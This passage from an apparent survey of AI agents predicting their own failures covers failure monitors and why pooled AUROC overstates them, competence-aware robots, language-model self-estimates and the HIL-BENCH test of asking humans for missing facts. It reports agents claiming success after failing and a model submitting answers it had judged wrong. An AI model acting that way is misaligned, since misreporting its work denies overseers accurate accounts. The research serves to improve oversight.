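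The subtraction also shows how much a human with the same information could improve on the agent. Suppose 30 percent of patients with a certain record are ill. The best answer from the record alone is "healthy", which is wrong 30 percent of the time. If the agent's error rate on this record is 32 percent, a doctor who sees only the same record can improve on it by at most two percentage points. On another record, the agent might be wrong 12 percent of the time and the best possible answer 2 percent, a gap of ten points. Under the cost rule, the agent should hand over when *p* − *q* exceeds *H*/*E*. If the human makes the best possible use of the same information, *q* equals *a*(*x*), so *p* − *q* equals *u*(*x*). With *H*/*E* at 5 percent, the agent should keep the first case and hand over the second, although its error rate is much higher on the first. But if the doctor also has a test result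 that the agent lacks, *q* is lower than *a*(*x*), and subtracting the noise understates the benefit of handing over.

Estimating the noise requires several outcomes for the same input, such as repeated laboratory measurements. Where these don't exist, Lahlou and colleagues set *a*(*x*) to zero and use the predicted error as an upper limit.

They require the error predictor to learn from cases outside the main model's training set. A model makes fewer errors on examples it was trained on, so a predictor that learned from those would underestimate how often the model fails on other examples. To obtain errors without extra data, they divide the training set into parts, train a temporary model on all parts but one, and record its errors on the part left out. In their image experiment, they divided CIFAR-10 by class, so the recorded errors came from classes the temporary model had never seen.

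The error predictor in this experiment received an estimate of how common similar inputs are in the training data and a measure of the main model's own uncertainty. It could learn from recorded errors how much weight to give each. On photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the CIFAR-10 classes, its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.43 with the size of the error, compared with 0.38 for the disagreement among several networks. Both methods distinguished house numbers from CIFAR-10 pictures with an AUROC of 0.933. Since every answer about a house number is wrong, the experiment tests only how well the method predicts the size of an error, and it includes no unfamiliar inputs that the main model gets right.

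### Predicting failure while an agent is working

An agent that uses tools may take dozens of steps before it fails, and a monitor can make a new prediction after each one. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes the usual way to train such a monitor, which is to cut each recorded run at many points and label every partial run with the final outcome. EarlyEval then trains two sets of decision trees, one to recognise runs that will succeed and one to recognise runs that will fail, because success has signs of its own beyond the absence of signs of failure. It gives long runs no more total weight than short ones. It aims to make testing cheaper by stopping a run once the outcome is clear.

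Labelling every step with the final outcome mislabels the sound steps in failed runs. If a run goes wrong at step 40, the 39 sound steps before it are also labelled "failure". *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) avoids this by finding the first critical error that the agent did not correct and treating only the steps from there on as part of a failure. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) found that only a small fraction of the turns in failed runs were highly relevant to the outcome, and that these often came late. Its predictor learns which turns matter using only the final outcomes.

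An agent's uncertainty before the end of a run is also a poor predictor of failure. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), search agents that reached a correct answer were 15 percentage points more confident at the final step than on average over the first 70 percent of the run, while those that reached a wrong answer were 6 points less confident. Agents often abandon one line of search for another, so low confidence halfway through may only mean that the agent is about to switch to a better one.

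*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) allows no alarms during the early steps of a run because those steps are noisy. Its monitor is a language model with small added classifiers, trained on runs in which another model tried to repair software. The developers set the share of successful runs that the monitor may wrongly stop, then try to catch as many failing runs as possible.

### Robots that are about to fail

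The same method works on robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models often receive instructions they weren't trained on, and *SAFE* (2025) argues that a detector that treats every unfamiliar scene as a failure is too strict for them. SAFE instead trains a small network on the robot model's activations from successful and failed attempts at several tasks. In a plot of these activations, failed attempts at different tasks ended up in the same region, which suggests why the detector might carry over to new tasks. In one attempt, the activations stayed outside this region until the robot dropped a pot.

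In simulation, one version of SAFE reached an average AUROC of 0.81 on tasks it was trained on, the same as a nearest-neighbour distance. On new tasks, SAFE scored 0.78 and the distance 0.74, while random network distillation fell from 0.75 to 0.66. These distances didn't measure novelty alone, because the researchers had adapted them to measure how far an attempt was from past successes minus how far it was from past failures. The comparison therefore favours a trained network over distances as a way of using recorded failures, but it doesn't show how much the failures themselves help.

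An alarm also has to come in time for someone to act on it. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, annotated 3,180 robot attempts and marked the moment in each failed one when the robot made an obvious mistake or stalled and needed intervention. They removed everything after that moment from the training data, reasoning that a predictor trained on it would learn to recognise a cup on the floor instead of a grip about to slip. On new tasks, this improved their measure of early detection by up to 30 percent over the best previous trained predictor.

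Podolinsky and colleagues also set the alarm threshold differently. SAFE limits only the share of successful attempts that trigger an alarm, which limits needless handoffs but not silent failures. Their own method accepts a threshold only if labelled attempts show, with high confidence, that false alarms stay below one limit and early detections stay above another. On familiar tasks, both limits held every time the method found such a threshold. On new tasks, the limit on false alarms held in only 40 to 86 percent of those cases, compared with at most 21 percent for the other methods they tested. The monitor also predicts the kind of failure, such as a bad grip or a lack of progress, which could help a person taking over.

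### Hard tasks and failing runs

Researchers usually compute a monitor's AUROC by pooling runs of many different tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) showed that this pooled AUROC can be high even if the monitor has no information about the particular run it is scoring.

Their example uses two repair tasks from Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. An agent attempted each task ten times. It solved one nine times and the other once, so there were ten successes and ten failures in all. Imagine a predictor that never looks at a run and gives every attempt the failure rate of its task, 0.1 for the easy one and 0.9 for the hard one. AUROC compares each failure with each success, which makes 100 pairs:

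- In 81 pairs, the failure comes from the hard task and the success from the easy one. The failure has the higher score, so the predictor is right.
- In one pair, the failure comes from the easy task and the success from the hard one. The predictor is wrong.
- In 18 pairs, both runs come from the same task and have the same score. A tie counts half, so these contribute 9.

The total is 90 out of 100, which gives an AUROC of 0.900. Within each task every comparison is a tie, so the within-task AUROC is 0.500, the same as guessing.

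In general, if a share *w* of the pairs come from the same task and the same agent, the pooled AUROC is

*A*(pooled) = *w* · *A*(within) + (1 − *w*) · *A*(across)

where *A*(within) covers pairs of runs from the same task and *A*(across) covers all the others. In the Django example *w* is 18 percent. It shrinks quickly as the number of tasks grows, because each run then has many more partners from other tasks. In the benchmarks that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, *w* was less than 0.07 percent. At that level, a monitor that went from guessing to perfect foresight within every task would raise its pooled AUROC by less than 0.0004.

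They analysed more than 150,000 recorded runs in which agents attempted the same tasks repeatedly, most of them in software engineering. The table gives results for about 80,000 runs by three Llama 3 models. Like the predictor in the example, the "difficulty oracle" scores each run by how often the same model failed the same task in its other attempts.

| Predictor | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
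|---|---|---|
| Difficulty oracle, sees nothing of the run | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Monitor after 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| Monitor after 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| Monitor after 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| Monitor after 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

Published agent monitors often report pooled AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.94. A predictor that sees no part of the run can match the best of these if it has data from earlier attempts at the same task. That requirement rules it out for new tasks, but its performance shows that a high pooled AUROC proves little about a monitor.

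#### What early monitors can see

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also tested monitors built by others. EarlyEval, applied to 67,000 runs by a stronger coding model, reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent had done anything. Its within-task AUROC was 0.49 to 0.52 after one step and still below 0.58 at the end of the run. A second published monitor, which summarises a run as transitions between a few types of activity, had a within-task AUROC of 0.507 after one turn.

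An agent's activations might contain signs of failure that don't show in its behaviour. To check this, researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that look for a pattern in the activations, on runs by two open models. The average within-task AUROC was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other, where 0.5 is chance. The activations did contain plenty of information about the task, since the software project the agent was working on could be identified from them almost perfectly. One of the models had enough repeated attempts to rule out a within-task AUROC of 0.554 or more, though a weaker signal could still exist.

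*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) appears to contradict this. Its predictor forecast failures better than chance from what was visible after an agent's first tool call, even for groups of cases left out of training. But the researchers had deliberately corrupted the tool's output in some runs, so the predictor may have learned to recognise bad tool output rather than to foresee which of two runs under the same conditions will fail.

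The signal becomes stronger as a run goes on. Among runs of the Llama models that lasted at least ten turns, within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. This fits the decision in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* to suppress early alarms, in practice those in the first 20 steps. Measuring progress as a fraction of the whole run can make early prediction look better than it is, because nobody knows how long a run will be until it ends. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested the activity-based monitor a quarter of the way through each run, its AUROC was 0.630, compared with 0.566 at a fixed turn with about as much information available.

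Robots may be easier to monitor than software agents. SAFE used 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks in its physical experiments. Every task therefore had the same failure rate, so a predictor based only on the task would score 0.5. SAFE still did at least as well as the best alternatives in these experiments. But the scores cover whole attempts, including what happened after the robot had dropped something.

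#### When stopping a run pays

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested how useful these signals are by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token limit. One policy ranked 500 tasks by another model's success rate relative to token use, and started with the highest-ranked. With two million tokens, it solved 167 tasks, while a policy that took the tasks in turn solved 53. Knowing which tasks are hard was therefore very useful for deciding what to attempt.

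Stopping runs early did not help in a test on 250 tasks. When a monitor that could end a run after five turns was added to a policy that already chose its tasks well, the number of tasks solved fell slightly, by between 0.6 and 4.2 on average depending on the budget, which is consistent with no effect. In simulations of better monitors, stopping began to help only at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with ten million tokens, and 0.93 with five million, while real early monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55. On another set of runs, even a perfect monitor gave no benefit until the budget reached 25 million tokens.

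### Handing over at the start or during a run

A good estimate of a task's difficulty can justify giving the task to a human before the agent begins. Suppose that a mistake on one of the Django tasks counts as a loss of 100 and a handoff as a loss of 50, and that the human never errs. If the agent attempts everything, its ten failures add up to a loss of 1,000. Handing over all ten attempts at the hard task loses 500, and the one failure on the easy task adds 100, for a total of 600. Knowing exactly which runs would fail would reduce the loss to 500, so using difficulty alone achieves four fifths of the possible reduction. The human also doesn't have to take over half-finished work.

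If a task's failure rate is above the threshold, the agent should hand the task over at the start. If the rate is below the threshold, interrupting a run is justified only when evidence from that run raises the estimated chance of failure above it. Suppose the agent fails at a task 30 percent of the time and the threshold is 50 percent. By Bayes' rule, an alarm justifies a handoff only if it is at least 2.3 times as common in failing runs of that task as in successful ones. A monitor with a within-task AUROC of 0.5 usually provides no such evidence, however high its pooled score, and its alarms may stop work that was going well. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a case in which a monitor with strong test results lowered an agent's success rate in this way.

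The figures of 0.84 and 0.93 don't apply directly to handoff. In the replay, the only benefit of stopping a run was freeing the remaining tokens for other uses. A human who takes over can finish the task or prevent damage, so a weaker signal may be enough where mistakes have serious consequences and people are available.

Estimating difficulty in advance is also limited, because without earlier attempts a developer has to rely on the task description. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a model that used properties of the task to reach an AUROC of 0.841 on a well-known set of software repairs, but their own predictor, which used the text of the request and the project name, reached only about 0.60.

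### Few failures, new tasks and stronger agents

A failure predictor needs examples of failure, and good agents produce few. SAFE left out one simulated task, picking up a can of cola, because the robot succeeded 98 percent of the time. For each physical task, SAFE collected 30 failures, which would take about 1,500 attempts at a 2 percent failure rate.

ConfidNet also suffered from a shortage of errors to learn from. Corbière and colleagues mostly trained it on the same images as the classifier, which goes against the advice in *DEUP*. When they instead used a separate set with a tenth of the images, ConfidNet's average precision at detecting errors fell from 57 to 33 percent for a small network that reads handwritten digits. That network was over 97 percent accurate, so the separate set contained very few errors. On CIFAR-100, a harder collection with 100 classes, the classifier was right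 on 96 percent of its training images but only 66 percent of the separate ones. The separate set therefore supplied enough errors, and ConfidNet did slightly better with it.

*VLA-FAIL* (2026) avoids the shortage of recorded failures by monitoring robots without using any. It combines the Mahalanobis distance of the robot model's activations with a check on whether successive plans for the same movement agree.

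Predictors also lose accuracy on kinds of work that their training cases didn't include. In Kamath and colleagues' experiments, extra training questions helped most when they resembled the new ones. Two trivia collections that both used web snippets helped each other, but none of the collections helped much with questions that require combining several facts. The predictor also did poorly on a kind of failure it had never seen. When the researchers added questions that the passage doesn't answer, which look like ordinary ones, using the predictor's score to identify them gave 54 percent accuracy overall, compared with 49 percent for always choosing the more common response.

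Across 17 models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that failures within a task were harder to predict in more capable models (correlation −0.66). The within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. These figures for single models are rough, because all 17 had only about 1,000 pairs of runs from the same task between them. But the Llama models had far more pairs, and their AUROC after ten turns also fell, from 0.636 for the smallest to 0.569 for the largest. A weak agent may fail in obvious ways, such as repeating a command that doesn't work, while a strong agent's remaining failures may look like competent work. The models also differed in other respects, so capability may not be the cause.

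Each new version of an agent also makes the old records less useful. Lahlou and colleagues point out that a model's error on an input usually shrinks after the model trains on that input, so a predictor trained on the earlier errors would overestimate the risk. A developer who retrains an agent on its failures therefore has to collect new failures for the predictor.

### Waiting for repeated failures

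An agent can also ask for help after it has failed several times, instead of predicting failure. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (Wang, He and Lu, 2026) tested this in Minecraft, where an agent had to make tools in a series of smaller steps. A step counted as failed if it took too long. The agent first tried to correct itself, and asked a human expert only after more than three failures in a row.

On hard tasks, such as making a stone pickaxe, the agent succeeded 10 percent of the time alone and 82 percent with help. Ten people who knew the game acted as experts and spent an average of 79 seconds on each hard task, about 6 percent of the total time. Part of the improvement came not from the trigger but from a language model trained to question the expert and turn the advice into a plan. When the expert instead read the agent's log and replied, success was 68 percent and the expert needed 310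 seconds.

Choosing how many failures to allow before handing over involves the same trade-off as any threshold. For the stone pickaxe task, raising the limit from one failure to three cut the human's share of the time from nearly 30 percent to 10 percent. Above three, success dropped sharply because the agent got into situations it couldn't recover from. For the easier wooden sword task, success stayed at 100 percent up to a limit of five.

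Repeated failure is strong evidence that an agent is stuck because it comes from the run itself. Suppose an agent is permanently stuck on half of the steps that give it trouble, and has an even chance of success at each attempt on the other half. The probability that it is stuck is 67 percent after one failure and 94 percent after four. Counting failures requires no training data, so it also works on new tasks and with new versions of the agent.

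Counting failures works only if the agent notices each failure and can continue after it. The agents with out-of-date experience nearly always reported success when they had failed, so their failure count would usually have stayed at zero. Waiting for a failure also doesn't help when the first one is irreversible. In that case, the agent has to hand over based on a prediction, even a poor one, or on novelty alone.

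## Agents' own estimates of what they can do

Counting failures shows that an agent is stuck only after it has failed, whereas a competence model estimates the agent's chances of success before it acts. The agent can use this estimate to decide whether to hand over to a human, take a longer route to avoid a door it can't open, carry out an action only while a person watches, or ask for a missing fact. A failure predictor may produce the same number, but it usually runs as a separate monitor that the agent doesn't use in planning. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) calls this kind of self-assessment machine self-confidence. The term covers a system's assessment of what it knows about the world and itself, and of how well it can reason about a task and carry it out.

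### Robots that plan how much help to use

Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, let an agent choose how much human involvement each action needs. Their main example has four levels of autonomy:

- Level 0: a person performs the action.
- Level 1: the agent proposes the action and waits for approval.
- Level 2: the agent acts while a person watches and can take over.
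- Level 3: the agent acts alone.

In one simulation, a robot delivers packages on a campus and has to cross roads and get through doors. It can see the colour of each door, but the colours mean different things in different buildings. The robot has to learn from people's reactions which doors it may open by itself.

The agent plans with three models. A domain model describes where each action leads and what resources it uses. An autonomy model lists the levels of autonomy the agent may use for each action in each situation. At first, for example, the robot could cross a road or open a door only with a person's approval, or leave the action to the person. A human feedback model predicts how likely a person is to approve, refuse or take over, and how much effort that will take. The agent learns these probabilities from people's responses.

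The planner then chooses an action and a level together. At level 1, the probability that action *a* takes the agent from state *s* to a different state *s′* is

*P*(approval) × *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*)

where *T* is the probability that the action leads there once the agent carries it out. If the person refuses, the agent stays where it is. The planner looks for the lowest expected total cost, including the cost to the human. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020) adds the condition that it must never choose a level the autonomy model rules out.

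Suppose the robot incurs a penalty of 1 for opening a door, 3 for asking for approval, 10 for having a person open the door, and 8 for taking a detour. If the robot asks and the person refuses, the person opens the door instead. With a 90 percent chance of approval, the average penalty for asking is 3 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.9, so the robot should go to the door and ask. With a 20 percent chance, the average rises to 11.2, and the detour has the lowest penalty. A trigger that fired only at the door would come too late for the detour.

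Basich and colleagues define competence as the level of autonomy that would be optimal if the agent knew exactly how the human would respond. This isn't always the highest level the human allows, because frequent interventions can make a high level worse than a lower one. Competence in this sense depends on the human as well as the agent, so a supervisor who underestimates a robot and refuses things it could do makes it less competent. A supervisor who approves too readily is more worrying for an operator, because the robot learns to go ahead where it will fail.

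Learning from people also has the advantage that the system has to recognise the limits on its autonomy but needn't know the reasons for them, as *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) emphasises. People can forbid a robot to operate unsupervised in freezing weather, for instance, even if its sensors can't detect black ice.

An agent can learn how people respond at a given level of autonomy only by trying it, and trying too high a level may be dangerous. The 2020 system therefore has to get a person's permission before it explores a level it isn't yet allowed to use. Basich and colleagues proved that the agent's choices converge to the most efficient levels if the human's responses are consistent and eventually settle down, the agent keeps meeting every situation, and the human is willing to allow each level along the way.

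The robot must also be able to tell the relevant situations apart. If it can open doors by pushing but not by pulling, and can't see which kind a door is, a supervisor's correct answers will look random to it, and it will settle on a low level of autonomy for both kinds. The 2022 version gradually adds distinctions that help explain the supervisor's answers.

The table shows how the simulated robot carried out its actions when it repeated the same delivery.

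| How the action was carried out | First delivery | Delivery 25 | Delivery 100 | Delivery 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person acts | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
| Robot asks for approval | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Person supervises | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Robot acts alone | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

By delivery 150, after about 275 responses from people, the robot was choosing the most efficient level in almost every situation it could still reach. When the start and destination changed with each delivery, it took about 450 deliveries and 375 responses to get close to this result across the whole campus. All the responses came from help the robot needed anyway, so training it took no extra work.

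### Predicting where vision will fail

A robot that learns only from people's reactions needs some experience of each kind of obstacle. With introspective perception, a robot predicts from its raw sensor data where its vision will go wrong. *Introspective Perception* (2016) introduced the concept and argued that these data predict errors better than the uncertainty of the vision system's classifier does. In *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021), Rabiee, Basich and colleagues used such predictions to choose routes.

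Their robot judges distances by comparing images from two cameras, which can go wrong on reflective surfaces or ones without texture. The system works in three stages:

1. A network learns to mark the parts of an image where the distance estimate is probably wrong. A depth camera provides the correct distances during training, so nobody has to label the errors by hand.
2. Two further networks learn from recorded navigation failures which of these errors lead to a collision or leave the robot stuck. The system predicts a failure only if both networks find evidence of one.
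3. On the job, the robot updates its estimate of the failure probability for each section of its map, and plans the route with the lowest expected cost, counting both travel time and recovery from failures.

This division makes good use of scarce failure data, because vision errors are common and the robot can record them automatically, while collisions are rare and expensive. Rabiee and colleagues also trained a single network to predict navigation failures directly from images. It did about as well as the divided system in an environment it had seen, but much worse in a new one.

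The robot combines evidence from repeated passes by adding log odds, where the odds are the probability of failure divided by the probability of success:

*l*ₜ = *l*ₜ₋₁ + log(*p*ₜ / (1 − *p*ₜ)) − *l*₀

Here *l*ₜ is the log odds of failure after pass *t*, *p*ₜ is the failure probability predicted from the images on that pass, and *l*₀ is the starting value of the log odds. Suppose the robot starts with a 1 percent chance of failure for a corridor. If the first prediction is 70 percent, the estimate rises to 70 percent. If the second prediction is also 70 percent, the estimate rises to 99.8 percent, because each prediction is strong evidence against the low starting value. The formula treats the two passes as independent, so the estimate is too high if the same misleading reflection caused both predictions.

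Rabiee and colleagues compared their introspective robot with one that counted its past failures at each place, and so had to fail at a place before it could learn to avoid that place. In a maze, the introspective robot completed all 11 tasks and the other robot completed 8. On an entire floor of a building, they completed 20 and 16 out of 20 tasks, and in simulation 97 and 83 out of 100.

The introspective system predicted more than 70 percent of failures in a simulated environment that was new to it. Most of its mistakes involved causes of failure that looked very different from those in its training data. A novelty detector might therefore catch some of the failures that this competence model misses.

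### Language models that predict their own success

Language models can state an estimate in words, so a developer can ask for one. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic distinguished two kinds of estimate. In the first, the model proposes an answer and then estimates the probability that it is true. In the second, the model estimates the probability that it knows the answer, without referring to any particular one. Models trained to make the second kind of estimate could partly do so for new kinds of questions, but their estimates were less well calibrated there. Yin, Sun and colleagues tested 20 models in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) and found some ability to recognise the limits of their knowledge, but considerably less than people have.

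The second form is often more useful for an agent. Judging a finished answer comes too late to stop the agent from deleting the wrong files or working on a task it was never going to finish.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) compared such advance predictions with actual results in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* In their first experiment, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and attempted the tasks separately. The researchers turned off the models' hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise solve the whole task before stating its prediction. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most ranked the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this. Among the Claude models, however, the more capable ones were less overconfident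 and tended to rank tasks better.

The second experiment tested whether models could use their estimates. Each model chose whether to accept each of nine coding contracts, offered one after another. It earned $1 for each success, lost $1 for each failure, and received the result of every contract it accepted. The researchers chose tasks of which each model could solve about half, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

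GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour over the nine contracts and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose even though it had not become better at ranking tasks. Accepting fewer contracts can raise profits because a model that accepts everything doesn't use its ability to tell tasks apart. Suppose that 50 of 100 contracts are solvable, and that each success earns $1 and each failure loses $1. A model that accepts all 100 earns nothing. If it accepts only the 50 that look best to it, and 32 of those are solvable, it earns $32 − $18 = $14.

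All the models made roughly rational choices given their own estimates, but the estimates were too high. Even after repeated failures, every model's average predicted chance of success stayed above 50 percent. An agent with such estimates would hand over to a human too rarely.

In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 software repairs and estimated their chance of success after each tool call. Most models' predictions did not improve as they became familiar with the task, although Barkan and colleagues had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and slowly on tasks they went on to fail, so at first their estimates separated the two better. But their confidence on the failed tasks kept rising, and the estimates eventually separated them less well than at the start. Several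 of these models separated them much better when they reviewed the submitted answer. Models with reasoning turned on did no better than the others, and some did worse.

These rankings, like the pooled AUROCs of failure monitors, compare different tasks, so a model can do well just by recognising which tasks are hard. The Sonnet models' confidence rose on failing runs, which suggests that they were poor at noticing when a particular run was going wrong.

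Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* tests agents on general assistant tasks and airline customer service, and reports that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. But the models' ability to tell the tasks they will solve from the ones they won't has not changed in the same way on every test, and in some cases it has become worse.

Better self-prediction would also make an agent more useful to a cyberattacker. As Barkan and colleagues note, a failed step in an attack can lead to detection, so it helps to know in advance which steps will fail.

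### Training that rewards accurate confidence

If training rewards only correct answers, a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and the model gains nothing from stating its confidence accurately. A scoring rule can supply the missing incentive. Let *y* be 1 if the model succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let *c* be its stated confidence. The Brier score is the squared difference, (*y* − *c*)². If the true chance of success is *p*, the expected penalty is

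*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*²

which is smallest when *c* = *p*. Squaring is essential here. With a penalty equal to the plain difference between *y* and *c*, a model with a 70 percent chance of success would have an expected penalty of 0.42 for saying 70 percent and only 0.30 for claiming certainty.

Damani, Puri and colleagues tested such a reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). The model receives *y* − (*y* − *c*)², the usual reward for a correct answer minus the Brier score. When the stated confidence *c* equals the probability *p* of being correct, the expected reward is *p*², so the model still gains by becoming more accurate. Deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence yields a reward of zero. Training with this reward improved calibration without reducing accuracy, even on kinds of questions not used in training, while ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration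 worse. The models stated their confidence after working on the question, so the experiment tested how well they judge an answer, not how well they predict success in advance.

A calibrated model's estimates may still be a poor trigger for handing over. A model that succeeds on 70 percent of tasks and estimates a 70 percent chance of success on every task is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 and its average Brier score is 0.21. If it instead correctly estimated a 90 percent chance on half of the tasks and a 50 percent chance on the other half, its Brier score would fall to 0.17. The reward therefore favours telling tasks apart. But a model can correct its overconfidence by lowering all its estimates, while telling tasks apart requires information about each one. This may partly explain why research at Princeton University finds progress in calibration but no clear progress in distinguishing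 tasks.

### Familiarity and the feeling of knowing

An agent's estimate of its own competence could predict success reasonably well without measuring ability. If the agent fails mostly on unfamiliar tasks, it could make these predictions just by judging how familiar each task is. The estimate would then in effect be a novelty detector and, like one, would miss failures on familiar tasks.

People can feel that they know an answer because the terms of the question are familiar, even when they have never learned the answer. Psychologists call this sense that one could recall an answer, before recalling it, a "feeling of knowing". In an experiment published in 1992, Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter had people practise arithmetic problems. The participants then had to decide very quickly whether to recall or calculate the answer to each problem. Some problems combined familiar numbers with a different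 operation, so the participants had never learned the answer. They still tended to choose recall when they had seen the numbers often.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found something similar inside language models in *Do I Know This Entity?* They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Across all four categories, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. The unknown-name feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a song called "Turquoise Submarine".

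These features also affect whether the model declines to answer. The smaller Gemma model sometimes declined questions about unknown names. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature, it declined almost every time, and it also declined a question about a famous basketball player. When they removed the network's ability to represent this feature, it declined much less often. Strengthening the known-name feature had a weaker effect overall, but in one example the model then gave false details about a fictional player called Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model.

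Anthropic described a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. The model declines to answer by default, and features for known names suppress that default. The mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but lacks the fact in question. When asked for a paper by a well-known AI researcher, the model named one that other people had written.

The Gemma features measure something between novelty and competence. Ferrando and colleagues found them by comparing names the model had facts about with names it didn't, which makes them a measure of knowledge. But the features were measured at the last token of the name, and these models read from left to right, so the features can't reflect anything later in the question. A famous player's name activates the known-name feature whether the question asks for his birthplace or the name of his primary school teacher. Familiarity with the name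 is a poor guide to whether the model can answer the second question.

Other evidence suggests that models' self-estimates can reflect more than familiarity. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model's estimate of whether it knew an answer rose when the prompt included relevant information. This information made the model better able to answer the question without making the question more familiar. Ferrando and colleagues also found features that seem to represent uncertainty and help predict wrong answers.

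What a competence estimate measures therefore depends on how the competence model is built. The delivery robot's estimates came from people's responses, so a familiar door that people kept refusing to let it open would get a low estimate. A language model's stated confidence may combine familiarity with real evidence about the task. To separate the two, researchers would have to compare its estimates on unfamiliar tasks it can do with those on familiar tasks it fails, as Reder and Ritter did by changing the operation in a problem but keeping the numbers.

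### When the agent lacks information

An agent can fail a task because it lacks skill or because nobody has told it a fact it needs. An estimate of the failure probability doesn't distinguish these cases, but they call for different kinds of help. Suppose an agent has a 90 percent chance of failing, and a human who takes over has a 5 percent chance. Count a mistake as a loss of 100, a question as a loss of 2 and a handoff as a loss of 20. An answer lowers the agent's chance of failure to 10 percent if a fact is missing, but doesn't change it if skill is missing. The agent should therefore ask when it lacks a fact (an expected loss of 12, against 25 for a handoff) and hand over when it lacks skill (25, against 92 for asking).

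| What is missing | Act without help | Ask, then act | Hand over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact | 90 | 12 | 25 |
| Skill | 90 | 92 | 25 |

When an agent lacks a fact, its best choice is to ask for it and keep control of the task. Asking is slightly worse than doing nothing if the agent lacks the necessary skill, and it should then hand the task over to a human.

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki et al., 2026) tested whether agents notice missing facts. It used 300 tasks that leading models could mostly solve, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. Experts created three to five gaps in each task. Some gaps were missing information, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" without a definition of quick. Others were ambiguous requests or contradictory instructions. Agents could not reasonably guess the answers or find them by searching, but they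 could ask a simulated human. This was a language model that gave the missing information if a question targeted one of the gaps and otherwise replied "irrelevant question".

The four models in the main test solved 75 to 89 percent of the tasks in at least one of three attempts when they had all the information up front. When they had to decide for themselves whether to ask, they solved 4 to 24 percent. The table gives the results for each kind of task.

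| Model | Queries, full information | Queries, must ask | Gaps resolved | Software, full information | Software, must ask | Gaps resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 67% | 2% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 67% | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 69% | 9% | 35% |

The success rates are low partly because an agent has to resolve every gap to solve a task. If it had a 61 percent chance of resolving each of four gaps, independently, it would resolve all four in only 14 percent of attempts. Trinh and colleagues therefore also report Ask-F1, which combines the share of gaps that an agent's questions resolve (recall) with the share of its questions that target a gap (precision):

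Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80 percent recall but only 8 percent precision, which gives it an Ask-F1 of 14.5 percent. No model in the table scored above 58 percent on either kind of task.

Most gaps became visible only after the agent started work. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61 percent of the gaps when it could look at the database, but only 11 percent when it could just read the task and ask questions. An estimate made only at the start, like those in Barkan and colleagues' first experiment, would therefore miss most of the reasons to ask.

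Agents also failed to act on doubts they had already expressed. Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failed attempts. The GPT models typically acted on wrong assumptions and rarely noticed that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that a database task was impossible and then submitted an answer anyway. The classifier attributed some of its failures to pursuing the wrong goal or making up information. In 45 percent of these failures without access to the simulated human, it submitted an answer despite clear evidence that the answer was wrong. The share was 40 percent when it could have asked the simulated human. Each percentage is based on only 20 attempts. An agent therefore needs a rule for asking a human when it has doubts, in addition to a competence model.

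#### Instructions and training

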